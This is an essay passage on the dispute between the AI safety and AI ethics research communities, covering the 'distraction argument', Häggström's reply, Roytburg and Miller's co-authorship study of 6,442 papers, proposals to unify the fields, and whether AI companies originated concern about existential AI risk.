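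The main complaint against AI safety is that it hides the harm AI is already doing. This complaint is nearly as old as the name "alignment". Jaron Lanier made it in November 2014, in the talk that prompted Russell's reply on Edge. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call it the "distraction argument". Critics argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so effort spent on unlikely future disasters leaves less for people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, was milder in 2025. It took long-term risks seriously, but objected to making AGI the sole focus and to the "outsized resources" that longtermists and effective altruists receive.

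Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replied that the argument assumes a fixed supply of attention, whereas interest in one kind of danger from AI may increase interest in all of them. He cites two early studies. One found that AI ethics gained considerable attention and resources in the months after two widely publicised open letters about AI risk in spring 2023. The other, an experiment, found more support for work on AI ethics among people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety. Häggström, whose sympathies are with AI safety, considers neither study conclusive. The first cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of GPT-4, which came out at about the same time.

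No comparable study covers 2014 to 2018. The safety field was too small to have taken much money from anything else, and there is no reason to think Musk would otherwise have given his $10 million to research on biased algorithms. But newspaper editors who ran a story about killer robots may well have dropped one about bias.

The dispute depends largely on whether the danger is real. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker dismissed it as a "ghost story", and if she is right, even a small amount of research on it is wasted. Häggström complains that such critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments. He also found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethicists. That may not mean they are less tolerant, because a group that already has the public's attention has less reason to complain about losing it. Engineers also object to AI ethics on the grounds that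 a demand for justice or inclusivity may be too vague to apply when training a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument".

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the division. They used lists of keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper and author by the share of safety and ethics keywords, and looked at who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, compared with the roughly half expected if people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

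The division is probably less sharp than 83.1% suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own field. These percentages combine to give 83.1% only if every researcher counted was labelled either "safety" or "ethics". Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Their data begin in 2020, so they do not show when the division began.

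Several people have proposed ways to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Roytburg and Miller argue that researchers in both fields want to understand how opaque models reach their decisions, and that both need reliable ways for people to supervise complex systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, which would include most of AI ethics. They find the definition appealing, but note that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

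### Whether companies invented the concern

Concern about distant AI risks did not originate with AI companies, though some critics suspect the companies encourage it to distract people from the harm their products are doing now. Wiener published his warning in 1960. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded MIRI in 2000, ten years before DeepMind existed and fifteen before OpenAI. Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with part of James Martin's gift to Oxford. According to institute lore in *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, Martin had been "blown away" by his talk about existential risk. The spending survey found no company spending on technical safety research in 2014.

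Torres believes the influence ran the other way. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the movement, and that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for what such companies do. This goes too far if it means that nobody would have pursued AGI without the movement, but DeepMind's history supports part of it. Shane Legg had won a prize from MIRI before he co-founded DeepMind, and Thiel backed both organizations.

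The technology industry's wealth was nevertheless important. Musk paid for FLI's first grants, and Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. These donors made an existing concern much larger, and several of them also invested in AI. Critics therefore have good reason to ask how companies have used the concern since, particularly when lobbying over regulation, but the founding dates are not evidence of that either way.
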